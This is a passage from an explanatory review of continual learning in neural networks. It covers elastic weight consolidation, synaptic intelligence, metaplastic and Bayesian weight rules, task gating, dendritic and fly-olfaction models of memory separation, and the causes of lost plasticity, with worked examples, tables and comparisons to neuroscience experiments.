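The two-weight unit shows what this shortcut can cost. After learning A, its weights are (1, 1), and B requires the first weight to be 0. If we treat the unit's output as the centre of a bell curve with a variance of 1, the Fisher information of each weight is the square of its input in A, which is 1 for both. Using half the squared error and $\lambda = 1$, EWC minimises

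$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2-1)^2$$

The minimum is at (0.5, 1), where the answer to A is 1.5 instead of 2 and the answer to B is 0.5 instead of 0. With the full table, in which all four entries are 1, the penalty becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w_1-1)^2 + 2(w_1-1)(w_2-1) + (w_2-1)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-2)^2$$

This is exactly the error on A, so the minimum is at (0, 2), which solves both tasks.

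| Penalty | Weights | Answer to A (correct: 2) | Answer to B (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 1$ | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 9$ | (0.9, 1) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Full table, $\lambda = 1$ | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help the diagonal version, because the errors on the two tasks always add up to 1. Task A depends only on the sum of the weights, so the second weight could rise to make up for a fall in the first. The middle term of the full penalty reduces the penalty when this happens. The diagonal version leaves that term out, so it penalises any change in either weight.

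A full table is infeasible for large networks, but researchers have built versions that keep the interactions between weights in the same layer. These do substantially better than diagonal versions, especially on long sequences of tasks.

### Digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted digits. The tasks all use the same pictures of handwritten digits, but the pixels are shuffled in a different fixed order for each task, so the tasks are equally hard and need different solutions. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. When changes to every weight were penalized equally, it forgot less but couldn't learn the second task properly. With EWC, it did well on three tasks in a row, and its average error grew only modestly over longer sequences.

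The researchers also checked whether different tasks depended on the same weights. When the shuffling affected only a small square in the middle of the picture, the important weights were much the same throughout the network. When it affected nearly the whole picture, the tasks used different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output, where the ten possible answers were the same.

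For a harder test, they trained one network on ten Atari games, switching between games and returning to each several times. A score at or above human level counted as 1, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have. The system had other help, including a module that recognised which game was being played, some settings specific to each game, and a store of recent experience for each game.

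To test the importance estimates, the researchers added noise to the weights of a network that had learned a single game. Noise that was larger in the supposedly unimportant weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect did as much damage as the first kind. The researchers concluded that EWC underestimates how much some weights matter.

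Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit experiments and also found that EWC reduced forgetting, but they couldn't match the accuracy originally reported. Over ten permuted tasks, EWC was clearly better than plain training only on the first task, partly because plain training forgot little. High values of $\lambda$ sometimes made training diverge, as expected when the penalty is too strong for the learning rate.

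### Measuring importance during training

EWC needs a separate calculation at the end of each task. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, proposed a method in which each weight builds up its own importance score as the network learns. When a weight changes by a small amount $\Delta w_i$, the error changes by about $(\partial L/\partial w_i)\,\Delta w_i$. Adding these up over the whole of training gives that weight's share of the total fall in error:

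$$\omega_i = -\sum_{\text{steps}} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i$$

The importance is this share divided by the square of the total distance $d_i$ the weight moved, plus a small constant $\xi$ that prevents division by zero:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{d_i^2 + \xi}$$

The method adds up these values over all earlier tasks and uses them in a penalty $c\sum_i \Omega_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2$, where $c$ is its equivalent of $\lambda$.

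Suppose the two-weight unit starts at (0, 0) and learns A. Its loss, half the squared error, falls from 2 to 0, and each weight gets credit for a drop of 1. Each weight moved by 1, so both importances are 1. With $c = 0.5$, learning B then leads to (0.5, 1), the same result as EWC. Like EWC, the method stores one importance per weight, so it has the same limitation.

Synaptic intelligence can also miss important weights. A weight that already has the right value before training never moves, so the method scores it as unimportant and doesn't protect it, even if the task depends on it. This could matter in pretrained networks, where many weights start out useful.

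Zenke and colleagues found that the method greatly reduced forgetting on the five pairs of digits. However, each pair had its own output units, so this was the easier task-incremental setting.

### New classes and confident networks

EWC does much worse in the class-incremental setting. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, cites a 2018 study by Kemker and colleagues in which EWC failed to learn new classes one after another.

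The Fisher information suggests a reason. Suppose a network with ten outputs has learned only 0s and 1s, so it gives a picture of a 1 almost no chance of being a 3. For a weight that leads to the output unit for 3, the Fisher information is the average of $p(1-p)$ times the square of the weight's input, where $p$ is the predicted chance of a 3. The first factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.001 at $p = 0.001$, so the springs on these weights are very weak. When the network later trains on 2s and 3s, the weights can change until it mistakes a 1 for a 3. The bell curve describes the error on old tasks only near the saved weights, and learning new classes can require moving far from them.

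Some of the poor results may also come from how researchers calculate importance. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports that papers rarely explain how they computed the Fisher information. It compares several common methods and concludes that a better choice would probably improve many published results for EWC. One common shortcut uses the correct answers instead of answers drawn from the network's predictions. With this shortcut, EWC would protect nothing in the two-weight unit, because the unit answers A perfectly, so the derivative is zero and both weights get an importance of zero.

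The blog post *Improving Weight Regularization Continual Learning Baselines* reports that common versions of EWC and synaptic intelligence need a small modification to identify which weights to protect, and that this change makes them perform much better on some tasks.

### When penalties pile up

When a network had to learn more than two tasks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a new penalty after each one, centred on the weights at that point. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that this counts the early tasks more than once. The weights after training on B already reflect the penalty for A, so a penalty centred on them protects A too. He argued that the Bayesian derivation leads to a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, in which each weight's importance is summed over all earlier tasks.

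Suppose tasks A, B and C would each set a single weight to a different value, $a$, $b$ or $c$, and all three are equally important. Training on all of them together would give the average. EWC with $\lambda = 1$ puts the weight at $a$ after the first task and at $(a+b)/2$ after the second. The two versions then differ on the third:

| Version | Weight after C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
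|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties | $\frac{a}{2}+\frac{b}{6}+\frac{c}{3}$ | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Huszár's single penalty | $\frac{a+b+c}{3}$ | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In a published reply, the DeepMind team defended its penalty as "empirically valid". The two positions are compatible because, as Huszár pointed out, a larger $\lambda$ for later tasks partly offsets the bias, so experimenters who tune $\lambda$ might never notice it. Another advantage of his version is that the program doesn't have to store a separate set of weights and importances for every task.

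However, the correction doesn't keep the network plastic. After nine equally important tasks, learning a tenth moves the weight only a tenth of the way to the value that task needs. That is the right compromise if all ten tasks matter equally and have to share the weight, but a network that keeps adding up importances eventually becomes too rigid to learn new tasks.

Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) call this "catastrophic remembering" in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*. They trained small networks, with 50 hidden units, on 200 permuted-digit tasks in a row. One method, FOO-VB Diagonal, follows the Bayesian approach but never discards old information. By the end, it was only about 70% accurate on tasks it had just learned.

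### Synapses that harden by themselves

EWC and synaptic intelligence need someone to mark the end of each task. Real synapses presumably don't need this. Other researchers have tried to build the protection into the weights themselves.

In 2018 Kaplanis and colleagues used Benna and Fusi's linked beakers as the weights of networks that learn from rewards. The slower beakers pull each weight back towards its older values, so the program needs no list of tasks. This worked on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. But Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues found in *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks* (2021) that the beaker rule didn't preserve memories when they applied it directly to their image networks. They attribute the failure to the rule's assumption that successive changes are random and independent. During training on one task, thousands of successive changes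 are strongly correlated, so they can fill even the slow beakers.

Their main method is simpler and resembles the cascade model, in which a synapse that is repeatedly strengthened becomes harder to weaken. It uses binary networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 when the network gives an answer. During training, each binary weight also has a hidden number, and the binary weight is simply that number's sign. Laborieux and colleagues changed only the updates that push a hidden number $h$ back towards zero, multiplying them by

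$$f(h) = 1 - \tanh^2(mh)$$

With $m = 1.35$, the value they used, such an update has its full effect when $h$ is near 0, 24% of that effect when $h$ is 1, and under 2% when $h$ is 2. A binary weight that training has repeatedly pushed in the same direction therefore becomes very hard to flip.

The table shows accuracy after six permuted-digit tasks. In the second row, the researchers protected weights at random.

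| Method | First task | Sixth task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.2% | 97.4% |
| Random protection | 29.0% | 96.8% |
| Lower learning rate for each new task | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| EWC | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Metaplastic weights | 96.9% | 97.3% |

Protecting random weights gave poor results, which is good evidence that the method's success depends on which weights it protects. The researchers also proved, for a simplified task, that the faster a hidden number grows, the more the error would rise if its binary weight flipped. In that task, a synapse's history is therefore a good guide to its importance.

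The method works in binary networks because once a weight has the right sign, its hidden number can keep growing without affecting the network's answers, whereas an ordinary weight stops near its best value. When the researchers applied the same rule to ordinary weights, the network couldn't keep more than three tasks above 90%. Even in binary networks, EWC made better use of small networks for up to ten tasks. With ten tasks, the metaplastic network kept the first ones but learned the last one less well. A more complex version with several linked variables per weight did the opposite, gradually forgetting the oldest tasks.

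### Forgetting on purpose

Bonnet and colleagues addressed rigidity by building gradual forgetting into a Bayesian method, Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU). Each weight has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which represents how uncertain the weight is. The program draws weights at random from these bell curves, measures the average error $C$, and updates both numbers:

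$$\Delta\mu = -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial \mu} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N\sigma_0^2}\,(\mu_0 - \mu)$$

$$\Delta\sigma = -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial \sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{2N\sigma_0^2}\,(\sigma_0^2 - \sigma^2)$$

In the first equation, $\sigma^2$ takes the place of the learning rate, so the more uncertain a weight is, the faster it changes. The second term in each equation produces the forgetting by drawing the weight back towards its starting mean $\mu_0$ and uncertainty $\sigma_0$. The rate depends on the memory window $N$, which is roughly the number of recent batches of data that the network should remember.

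On steady data, the uncertainty of a weight settles at

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{NH + 1/\sigma_0^2}$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the error, the same quantity that EWC approximates. With $\sigma_0 = 1$ and $N = 100$, a weight with a curvature of 1 settles at about 0.01, while a weight that doesn't affect the error stays at 1 and can learn about 100 times as fast. If $N$ were infinite, the uncertainty of every weight that mattered would keep shrinking towards zero, and the network would become rigid.

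On the 200 permuted-digit tasks, the researchers set the window to five tasks. MESU averaged 91.3% accuracy on the last five, compared with 88.5% for a version of EWC that keeps a running estimate of importance and 87.0% for synaptic intelligence. FOO-VB Diagonal had a higher average than MESU over all 200 tasks because it retained more of the old ones. So MESU's forgetting is an advantage only if recent tasks matter more, or if the network is too small to retain every task. MESU also requires choosing a window, and larger networks do best with longer ones.

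MESU also did better than EWC and synaptic intelligence on a sequence of 11 tasks with colour photographs. When the researchers split each task into 16 parts and cycled through the tasks, the other two methods got much worse, because the boundaries they rely on no longer separated the tasks. MESU still beat ordinary training by 2 to 17 percentage points. Its main drawback is that it repeatedly draws random weights, which takes a lot of computation in very large networks. According to *Apprentissage continu des IA* (2026), a French article from the research agency CNRS, the team next wants to adapt the approach to low-power devices.

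### How much of this is biology?

EWC is based on the idea from neuroscience that some synapses should become less plastic than others, but it doesn't model the tags and proteins involved in synaptic consolidation or the hours it takes. Its formula comes from a standard Bayesian approximation that doesn't depend on any fact about synapses, and French and Chater had already used a similar penalty in 2002 to preserve old learning in small networks. A real synapse also has no obvious way to calculate its importance from all the examples of a finished task.

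Kirkpatrick and colleagues call EWC's success "prima facie evidence" that protecting important connections may be fundamental to memory in the brain. That seems too strong, because EWC's penalty would work just as well on digits even if real synapses did nothing similar. Synaptic intelligence and the metaplastic binary networks are closer to biology because they estimate each connection's importance from its own history.

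MESU has a more direct link to neuroscience. Its rule closely resembles a model by Aitchison and colleagues, in which each real synapse tracks its own uncertainty and changes faster when that uncertainty is higher. Some evidence supports that model, since synapses whose responses vary more are also easier to strengthen or weaken. But both rules come from applying Bayes' rule to bell curves, so we would expect them to look alike whether or not the brain works this way. The evidence is also only about how quickly synapses change, and doesn't show that tracking uncertainty protects old skills.

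If brains do protect synapses one at a time, they probably face the same problem as diagonal EWC. In the two-weight example, protecting each weight separately could not raise the second weight, but replaying A would have. This is a reason to expect a brain to need replay as well as synaptic consolidation.

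## Can old and new learning be kept on separate units?

Replay and weight protection both let old and new tasks share the same weights, and try to limit the interference. The alternative is to keep the tasks apart. French's sparse patterns did this for single items, and ART does it by opening new categories. Other methods separate whole tasks, often by gating, in which a signal controls which units or synapses can be active or learn in a given context.

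### A new column for every task

The most thorough separation gives each task its own units. Progressive networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016, add a "column" of new units for each new task and freeze the existing ones. The new column receives signals from the old columns, so it can use the features they learned. Performance on the old tasks can't drop, because nothing that affects it changes. On Atari and 3D maze games, the method beat common ways of pretraining a network and then training it further.

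The network grows quickly as tasks are added. If every column has $n$ units per layer, the first column needs $n^2$ weights between two layers, the second needs $2n^2$ because it also takes input from the first, and so on. Ten tasks then take $55n^2$ weights, compared with $10n^2$ for ten unconnected networks. Transfer runs only from earlier columns to later ones. A frozen column can never improve, so it misses the benefit that Hess and colleagues found in training on old and new data together. Someone also has to identify the task at test time, so that the program uses the right column's answer.

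### Random subsets of one network

Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) kept the network at a fixed size. According to *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025), their method gives the network an outside cue identifying the current task, and each task uses a sparse subset of units that only partly overlaps with the subsets for other tasks. The program picks the subsets at random.

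If each task uses a fraction $p$ of the units, two tasks share $p^2$ of them. With $p = 0.2$, that is 4% of the network. This is still a fifth of the units that either task relies on, which sounds less safe. But training can change a weight between two gated layers only if the units at both ends are active, so a second task can reach only 4% of the first task's weights there. After $n$ more tasks, the share of the first task's weights that no other task has reached is

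$$(1-p^2)^n$$

The table applies this to two layers of 400 units each.

| Share of units per task, $p$ | Units two tasks share | Weights each task can use | First task's weights unreached after 9 more tasks | After 99 more tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 40,000 | 8% | almost none |
| 0.2 | 4% | 6,400 | 69% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 400 | 98% | 78% |

Smaller subsets protect old tasks better but leave each task less room to learn. The input weights are also more exposed than the table suggests, because every task uses the same pixels. At $p = 0.2$, a second task can change 20% of those weights.

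Gating at $p = 0.2$ can't prevent overwriting by itself over a hundred tasks. Masse and colleagues got their best results by combining it with the kind of weight protection used in EWC and synaptic intelligence. The two probably work well together because weight protection makes a network rigid if every weight has to work for a hundred tasks, but with gating, an average weight between the gated layers has to work for only four.

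When subsets are chosen at random, their overlap doesn't depend on what the tasks have in common. Learning Spanish after French would involve the same 4% overlap as learning to juggle after French.

### Branches of a single nerve cell

In the brain, the separate units may be smaller than a cell. A nerve cell receives most of its input through its dendrites, the branches that carry the spines described earlier. Cichon and Gan (2015), in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca(2+) spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity*, recorded surges of calcium (calcium spikes) in the upper branches of motor cortex cells in mice. Different movement tasks caused spikes on different branches of the same cell. A spike strengthened the spines active at that moment, and the change lasted.

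The researchers then inactivated somatostatin cells, inhibitory cells that act on dendrites. With these cells inactive, two tasks often caused spikes on the same branches. Spines that had grown stronger during one task weakened if they were active a few seconds before a spike from the other task, and learning the second task disrupted the mice's improvement on the first.

Silencing inhibitory cells could do harm in other ways, such as by making the whole area too excitable. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Somatostatin-expressing interneurons enable and maintain learning-dependent sequential activation of pyramidal neurons* (Adler, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), largely rules this out. Mice ran forward on a treadmill for 20 minutes and learned a steadier gait. After a second 20-minute session, the researchers tested forward running again.

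| Second session | Somatostatin cells | Earlier improvement in forward running |
|---|---|---|
| Running backward | working | kept |
| Running backward | silenced | lost |
| Running forward | silenced | kept |

Silencing the somatostatin cells was harmless unless the mice were learning something new. Adler and colleagues also found that the first session had shifted the order in which motor cortex cells fired, and that running backward with the somatostatin cells silenced undid this shift. When they blocked CaMKII, an enzyme involved in early potentiation, the shift survived. So the new task seems to have erased the old pattern by changing synapses, much as it would in an artificial network.

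Half of the somatostatin cells responded differently to running forward and backward, and three-quarters of those became more active in one task and less active in the other. *A dendritic disinhibitory circuit mechanism for pathway-specific gating*, an earlier modelling paper, had predicted that these cells would be selective for context, though in tasks where an animal follows different rules. When Adler and colleagues made the cells more active during training, the mice didn't improve at all. Learning apparently requires some of these cells to become less active while others stay active and protect earlier learning.

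It is less certain how often single branches act alone. In *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* (2019), Francioni and colleagues recorded 70 branches of 14 cells in the visual cortex of mice. Fewer than 3% of the calcium events were confined to one branch, and most of those were faint. When the researchers lowered the detection threshold by 30% in one branch of each pair, the share fell from 3.8% to 0.8%, so many of the "local" events had probably occurred in both branches but fallen just below the threshold in one. The mice were running or watching moving stripes, not learning a skill, and the motor cortex may be different, though the paper cites other work that found mostly cell-wide signals there too.

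Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories*, provide independent evidence that dendritic branches matter. When mice explored two places within a short time, both memories tended to activate the same stretches of dendrite and add clusters of spines there. Memories of unrelated visits did not. According to Neuroscience News' *Dendrites Link Memories Formed Close in Time*, mice that received a mild shock in one of two linked places later froze in both. Reactivating the dendrites active during the first visit was enough to link two memories. Sharing a branch may therefore be useful when two experiences belong together, with closeness in time as a rough guide to whether they do.

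### Opening one branch at a time

Onasch, Miehl and colleagues put dendrites and inhibition together in a computer model, which they published in *Neuron* in August 2026 as *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*. The model learns assemblies, groups of strongly connected cells that fire together and may represent a concept. Learning goes as follows:

1. Each simulated cell has a body that fires and several branches that receive input. Changes in strength happen at the branches.
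2. The balance between excitation and inhibition on a branch determines whether its synapses strengthen or weaken, and by how much.
3. Groups of inhibitory cells represent the context. In each context, they release certain branches from inhibition and keep the others closed to change.
4. When a stimulus arrives, the cells that respond to it strengthen their connections on the open branches and become an assembly.
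5. In a new context, different branches open. A new stimulus can recruit some of the same cells into another assembly, while the synapses on the closed branches keep their strengths.

Miehl's (2025) summary of the preprint reports that a network of 400 such cells formed stable assemblies this way. Assemblies in one simulated brain area could also learn to activate assemblies in another, or form associations with them, without damaging earlier assemblies. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from a Munich research cluster, adds that the network could recall an assembly from part of its input and learned to distinguish similar-looking letters and numbers by combining visual and auditory input.

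Restricting learning to one branch doesn't prevent forgetting if every branch still contributes to the answer. Suppose the two-weight unit has learned task A on one branch, with weights (1, 1), and a second branch starts learning task B with weights (0, 0). The input (1, 0) should now give 0, but the old branch contributes 1, so the new branch learns a first weight of −1. When the unit is tested on A again, the old branch still gives 2, but the new one adds −1, so the answer is 1 instead of 2, even though the weights that stored A haven't changed. If the gate also silences the branch that isn't in use, the new branch can stay at (0, 0), and the unit gets both tasks right.

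Inhibition could plausibly serve both purposes, since it lowers the voltage of the branch it acts on. Another recent model, described in *Dendritic excitatory-inhibitory balance and branch-specific gating enable selective recall of associative memories*, uses it for the second, to select which of several stored sets of memories a network can recall.

Onasch and colleagues' results all come from simulation. The mouse experiments support the mechanism's individual components, but nobody has shown that a context opens a particular set of branches across many cells, or where such a signal would come from. *Anterior lateral motor cortex enables contextual decision-making via dynamic reconfiguration*, a 2026 mouse study, found cells whose response to an odour depended on context. Its data are equally consistent with dendritic gating and with the context switching on pathways already built during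 training. A more decisive test would be to remove the inhibition from one branch while an animal learned a second task, and then check whether only the memory on that branch suffered.

### Dendrites in artificial networks

Iyer and colleagues (2022) gave artificial units a simple kind of dendrite in *Avoiding Catastrophe*. Each unit computes the usual weighted sum of its inputs. It also has several dendritic segments, each with its own weights $u_j$, which receive a list of numbers $c$ describing the context. The best-matching segment scales the unit's activity:

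$$\text{activity} = (w \cdot x + b)\;\sigma\!\left(\max_j\, u_j \cdot c\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the match into a factor between 0 and 1. Only the most active units in the layer then stay on. Suppose two units have sums of 2 and 1.5 for some picture, and only one can stay on. If the context gives them factors of 0.2 and 0.9, their activities are 0.4 and 1.35, so the second unit stays on, although the first would have stayed on without the dendrites.

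Each context selects its own sparse group of units, and training can let two groups share members. The network did well on robot-arm tasks learned together and on permuted digits learned in sequence. Unlike the branches in mouse cortex, its segments only recognise the context, and the knowledge of each task is stored in the units' ordinary weights. Tasks are therefore separated between units, as in Masse's method, so the network is not a test of whether one cell can store several memories on different branches.

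### The fly's sense of smell

Fruit flies separate odours without any obvious context signal. *Structural features of the fly olfactory circuit mitigate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (Zou, Zang and Ji, 2025) describes how signals from about 50 groups of smell inputs spread to around 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which samples about six groups. A large inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most strongly excited 5% or so of the Kenyon cells. If 100 cells fire for each odour, two unrelated odours will share only about five.

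Zou and colleagues trained a simulated copy of this circuit on ten classes of odour, two at a time, changing only the weights from the Kenyon cells to the outputs. The model stayed accurate throughout, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the Kenyon cells. Adding Kenyon cells reduced both forgetting and loss of plasticity until there were about 40 for each input, which is roughly the fly's own ratio. Making activity sparser reduced forgetting further, but too much sparseness left too few active cells to learn new odours well. The model did best with 1% of cells active, a somewhat smaller share than in real flies.

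The researchers then placed the circuit on top of a pretrained image network and tested it in the class-incremental setting. The image network stayed frozen and converted each picture into 768 numbers. Fixed random connections then spread these numbers over 30,000 artificial Kenyon cells. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the same system without the Kenyon cells.

| Pictures | Ordinary gradient descent | Synaptic intelligence |
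|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object | 22% | 8% |
| 200 species of bird | 25% | 15% |
| Mixed collection, 50 classes | 7% | 5% |

Part of this gain may come from size alone. With 100 classes, the full system has 3 million weights to train, while the version without Kenyon cells has 76,800. The odour simulations are better evidence that sparseness helps, because the researchers varied it without changing the number of cells.

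Competition between cells separates the patterns, and the large number of cells allows more combinations. Zou and colleagues explain the benefit by the fact that random patterns in a larger space are more likely to be perpendicular, but this can't be the whole reason. Sending 50 numbers through fixed positive connections to 2,000 cells doesn't separate the patterns, and tends to make them more alike, because every cell's input rises with the overall strength of the smell. The model also uses learning rules from engineering, since the fly's own rule is still unknown, so it supports the anatomy more than any account of how flies learn.

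In this design the input selects the units, so the network doesn't need to be told which task it is doing. But an input that requires different answers in different contexts will select the same units each time, so the circuit would probably do no better than an ordinary network on McCloskey and Cohen's word lists if nothing in the input marked which list was in use.

### Knowing which task it is

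*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) proposes that forgetting depends on how much information about the task reaches the weights that a network uses for its answer. To distinguish five equally likely tasks, a network needs $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. EWC and synaptic intelligence have no channel for this information, so their capacity is zero. A hypernetwork, which generates the weights of a second network from a code for the task, can have more than enough capacity. In tests of eight methods on the five pairs of digits, every method with zero capacity forgot a lot, and those with ample capacity forgot nothing.

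The comparison has limited scope. A network that is told which task it is doing has an easier problem to solve, and van de Ven's networks, trained on all the tasks together, recognised all ten digits without being told. A context signal can help prevent interference when the old data are no longer available, but memory does not require one.

Separation also creates the problem of choosing which units to use. Suppose a system has a perfect subnetwork for each of five pairs of digits. If it picks a subnetwork at random, it will be right 20% of the time, the same score as a network that has forgotten everything except the last pair.

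Iyer and colleagues had their network infer the context on the permuted digits. During training, the program averaged all the pictures in each task, and at test it chose the task whose average was closest to the new picture. This works for permuted digits because each shuffle moves the bright pixels to different places. It would fail in a version of Flesch's tree-planting task that didn't show the garden, since the trees look the same in both gardens and only the rule differs. There, a learner would have to make at least one mistake to discover that the rule had changed.

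Among newer designs, *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) uses one system to infer what to compute and another to carry it out. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* instead lets a network's own activity set the gates during recall, so recall still works at loads where a Hopfield network would normally collapse. But the weights in that model don't change after the memories are stored, so the paper hasn't shown that such gates can protect old memories from new learning.

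### When tasks should share

Separation is wasteful if the tasks have a lot in common. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) compares recurrent networks (whose units feed back into each other) that have a separate module for each task with ones that have a single module. It varies the size of the starting weights and how similar the tasks are (same, near or far, as in Holton's experiment). This paper and its companion, *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning* (2026), argue that the effect of modules depends on the dimensionality of the hidden patterns, meaning how many independent directions they spread over. Holton's results suggest a reason. Lazy networks give different items fairly distinct patterns from the start, so separate modules may add little. Rich learning puts tasks in a few directions, where they are more likely to interfere with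 each other.

Tasks can also share some parts and differ in others. In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) built tasks from two cues, one showing which feature mattered (such as colour or shape) and the other showing which finger should respond. They trained networks on some cue combinations, tested and then trained them on new ones, and retested them on the first set. Some networks had gates that the cues controlled, and these networks learned how to set the gates by gradient descent.

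With two features and two fingers, a gated network still got 88.5% of the first set right at the end of training, compared with 68% for an ordinary network. But before training on the new combinations, all the networks got only about a quarter of them right. In the first set, colour had always gone with one finger and shape with the other, so the networks could not learn from it which cue controlled what.

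Zhang and colleagues used three features and three fingers to compare training on three of the nine combinations with training on six. After training on six, an ordinary network got 49% of the new combinations right, and the networks that used cues to select information got 66% to 95%. The gated networks also remembered the first set almost perfectly. Besides having more tasks, however, the larger set linked them all, because each cue now appeared in two combinations. The researchers therefore used four features and four fingers to compare sets of eight tasks that were either linked or split into unconnected groups. The links strongly affected both memory and generalisation, and the networks that selected information benefited most.

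This suggests a better way to use separation than giving each task its own module. Pairing four features with four fingers makes 16 tasks, which would need 16 modules, but a network with a separate part for each feature and each finger needs only eight parts. It can then practise an old part while learning a new task, though a change that suits the new task can still harm every old task that uses that part.

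## Why do networks lose the ability to learn?

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can get steadily worse at learning new ones. Psychologists described this loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000, but few later experiments ran long enough to show it.

### Two thousand pairs of pictures

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built a long sequence of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the same network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The next task used another pair, and because the 1,000 kinds of object make about half a million pairs, the network rarely saw the same pair twice. The tasks didn't get harder, so even a network that forgot everything between them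 could have done as well on the last one as on the first.

In an earlier version of the study, Dohare's *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. A linear network with no hidden layers also scores about 77%, so by then the hidden layers were adding almost nothing. Accuracy fell at every learning rate the researchers tried, though at some rates it rose first.

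In a second experiment, the network learned 100 kinds of object, five more at a time, and kept training on all the earlier pictures, so it had little chance to forget. Up to about 40 kinds, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. By 100 kinds, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using a standard method of learning from rewards. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot adapted worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps, the point at which researchers typically stop such experiments, and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt. The network had forgotten how to walk and then couldn't relearn.

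### How a unit dies

Many networks pass each hidden unit's sum through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Gradient descent changes a unit's incoming weights in proportion to the slope of this function, which is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. Suppose a unit has one input between 0 and 1, a weight of 1, and a bias (a constant added to the sum) of −2. Its sum never rises above −1, so the slope is always 0. Researchers call such a unit dead because its weight never changes, however wrong the network's answers are.

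A change of task can push many units towards this state. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a network to memorise random labels for pictures of digits, then reshuffled the labels. The network's confidence in its old answers fell before it learned the new ones. While its confidence was falling, the updates often moved a unit's sum in the same direction for every picture, and the number of dead units jumped, though some recovered later.

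*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) explains why the push is usually downwards. While the network learns a task, its output weights come to rely on the units that are active. When the task changes, the network's confident answers are wrong, and gradient descent corrects them partly by making those units less active. Pixel values and ReLU outputs are never negative, so lowering a unit's weights lowers its sum for every input, and this happens again with each new task.

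The popular training method Adam can make the push stronger. It sets the size of each step by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, the first average keeps 90% of its old value at each update and the second keeps 99.9%. If gradients have been close to zero and then jump to a new constant value, the first average catches up much sooner than the second, and the steps grow to about 6.6 times their normal size within a dozen updates. If both averages keep 99%, the steps never exceed the normal size. Dohare and colleagues found that this setting helped the robot a lot but didn't fully solve the problem.

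### What causes the loss, and what only accompanies it?

On a sequence of 800 permuted-digit tasks, Dohare and colleagues saw three changes as the network got worse at learning. Up to 25% of its units died, its weights grew, and its hidden patterns spread over fewer dimensions. They measured the last of these by the effective rank. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th independent direction in the hidden patterns, then

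$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 99% and 1% give 1.06.

All three changes might be side effects of something else, so the best evidence comes from experiments that alter one thing at a time. Nakatsuka and Kubo altered only the slopes. In a network that had lost plasticity, they restored the slopes its units had early in training, with an adjustment that kept every output the same at the moment of the swap. They also gave the early network the later slopes. The table shows how much these swaps changed accuracy on the next task, in percentage points.

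| Tasks | Worn-out network, early slopes | Early network, worn-out slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Three small experiments | +21 to +76 | −6 to −68 |
| Pairs of ImageNet pictures | +15.7 | −21.2 |
| Permuted digits | −3.4 | −12.5 |

So losing slope causes these networks to lose plasticity, but restoring the slope isn't always enough to bring it back. Counting dead units is a poor substitute for this test. A network trained with a low learning rate kept its plasticity on the ImageNet pairs even though 48.6% of the units in its last hidden layer were dead.

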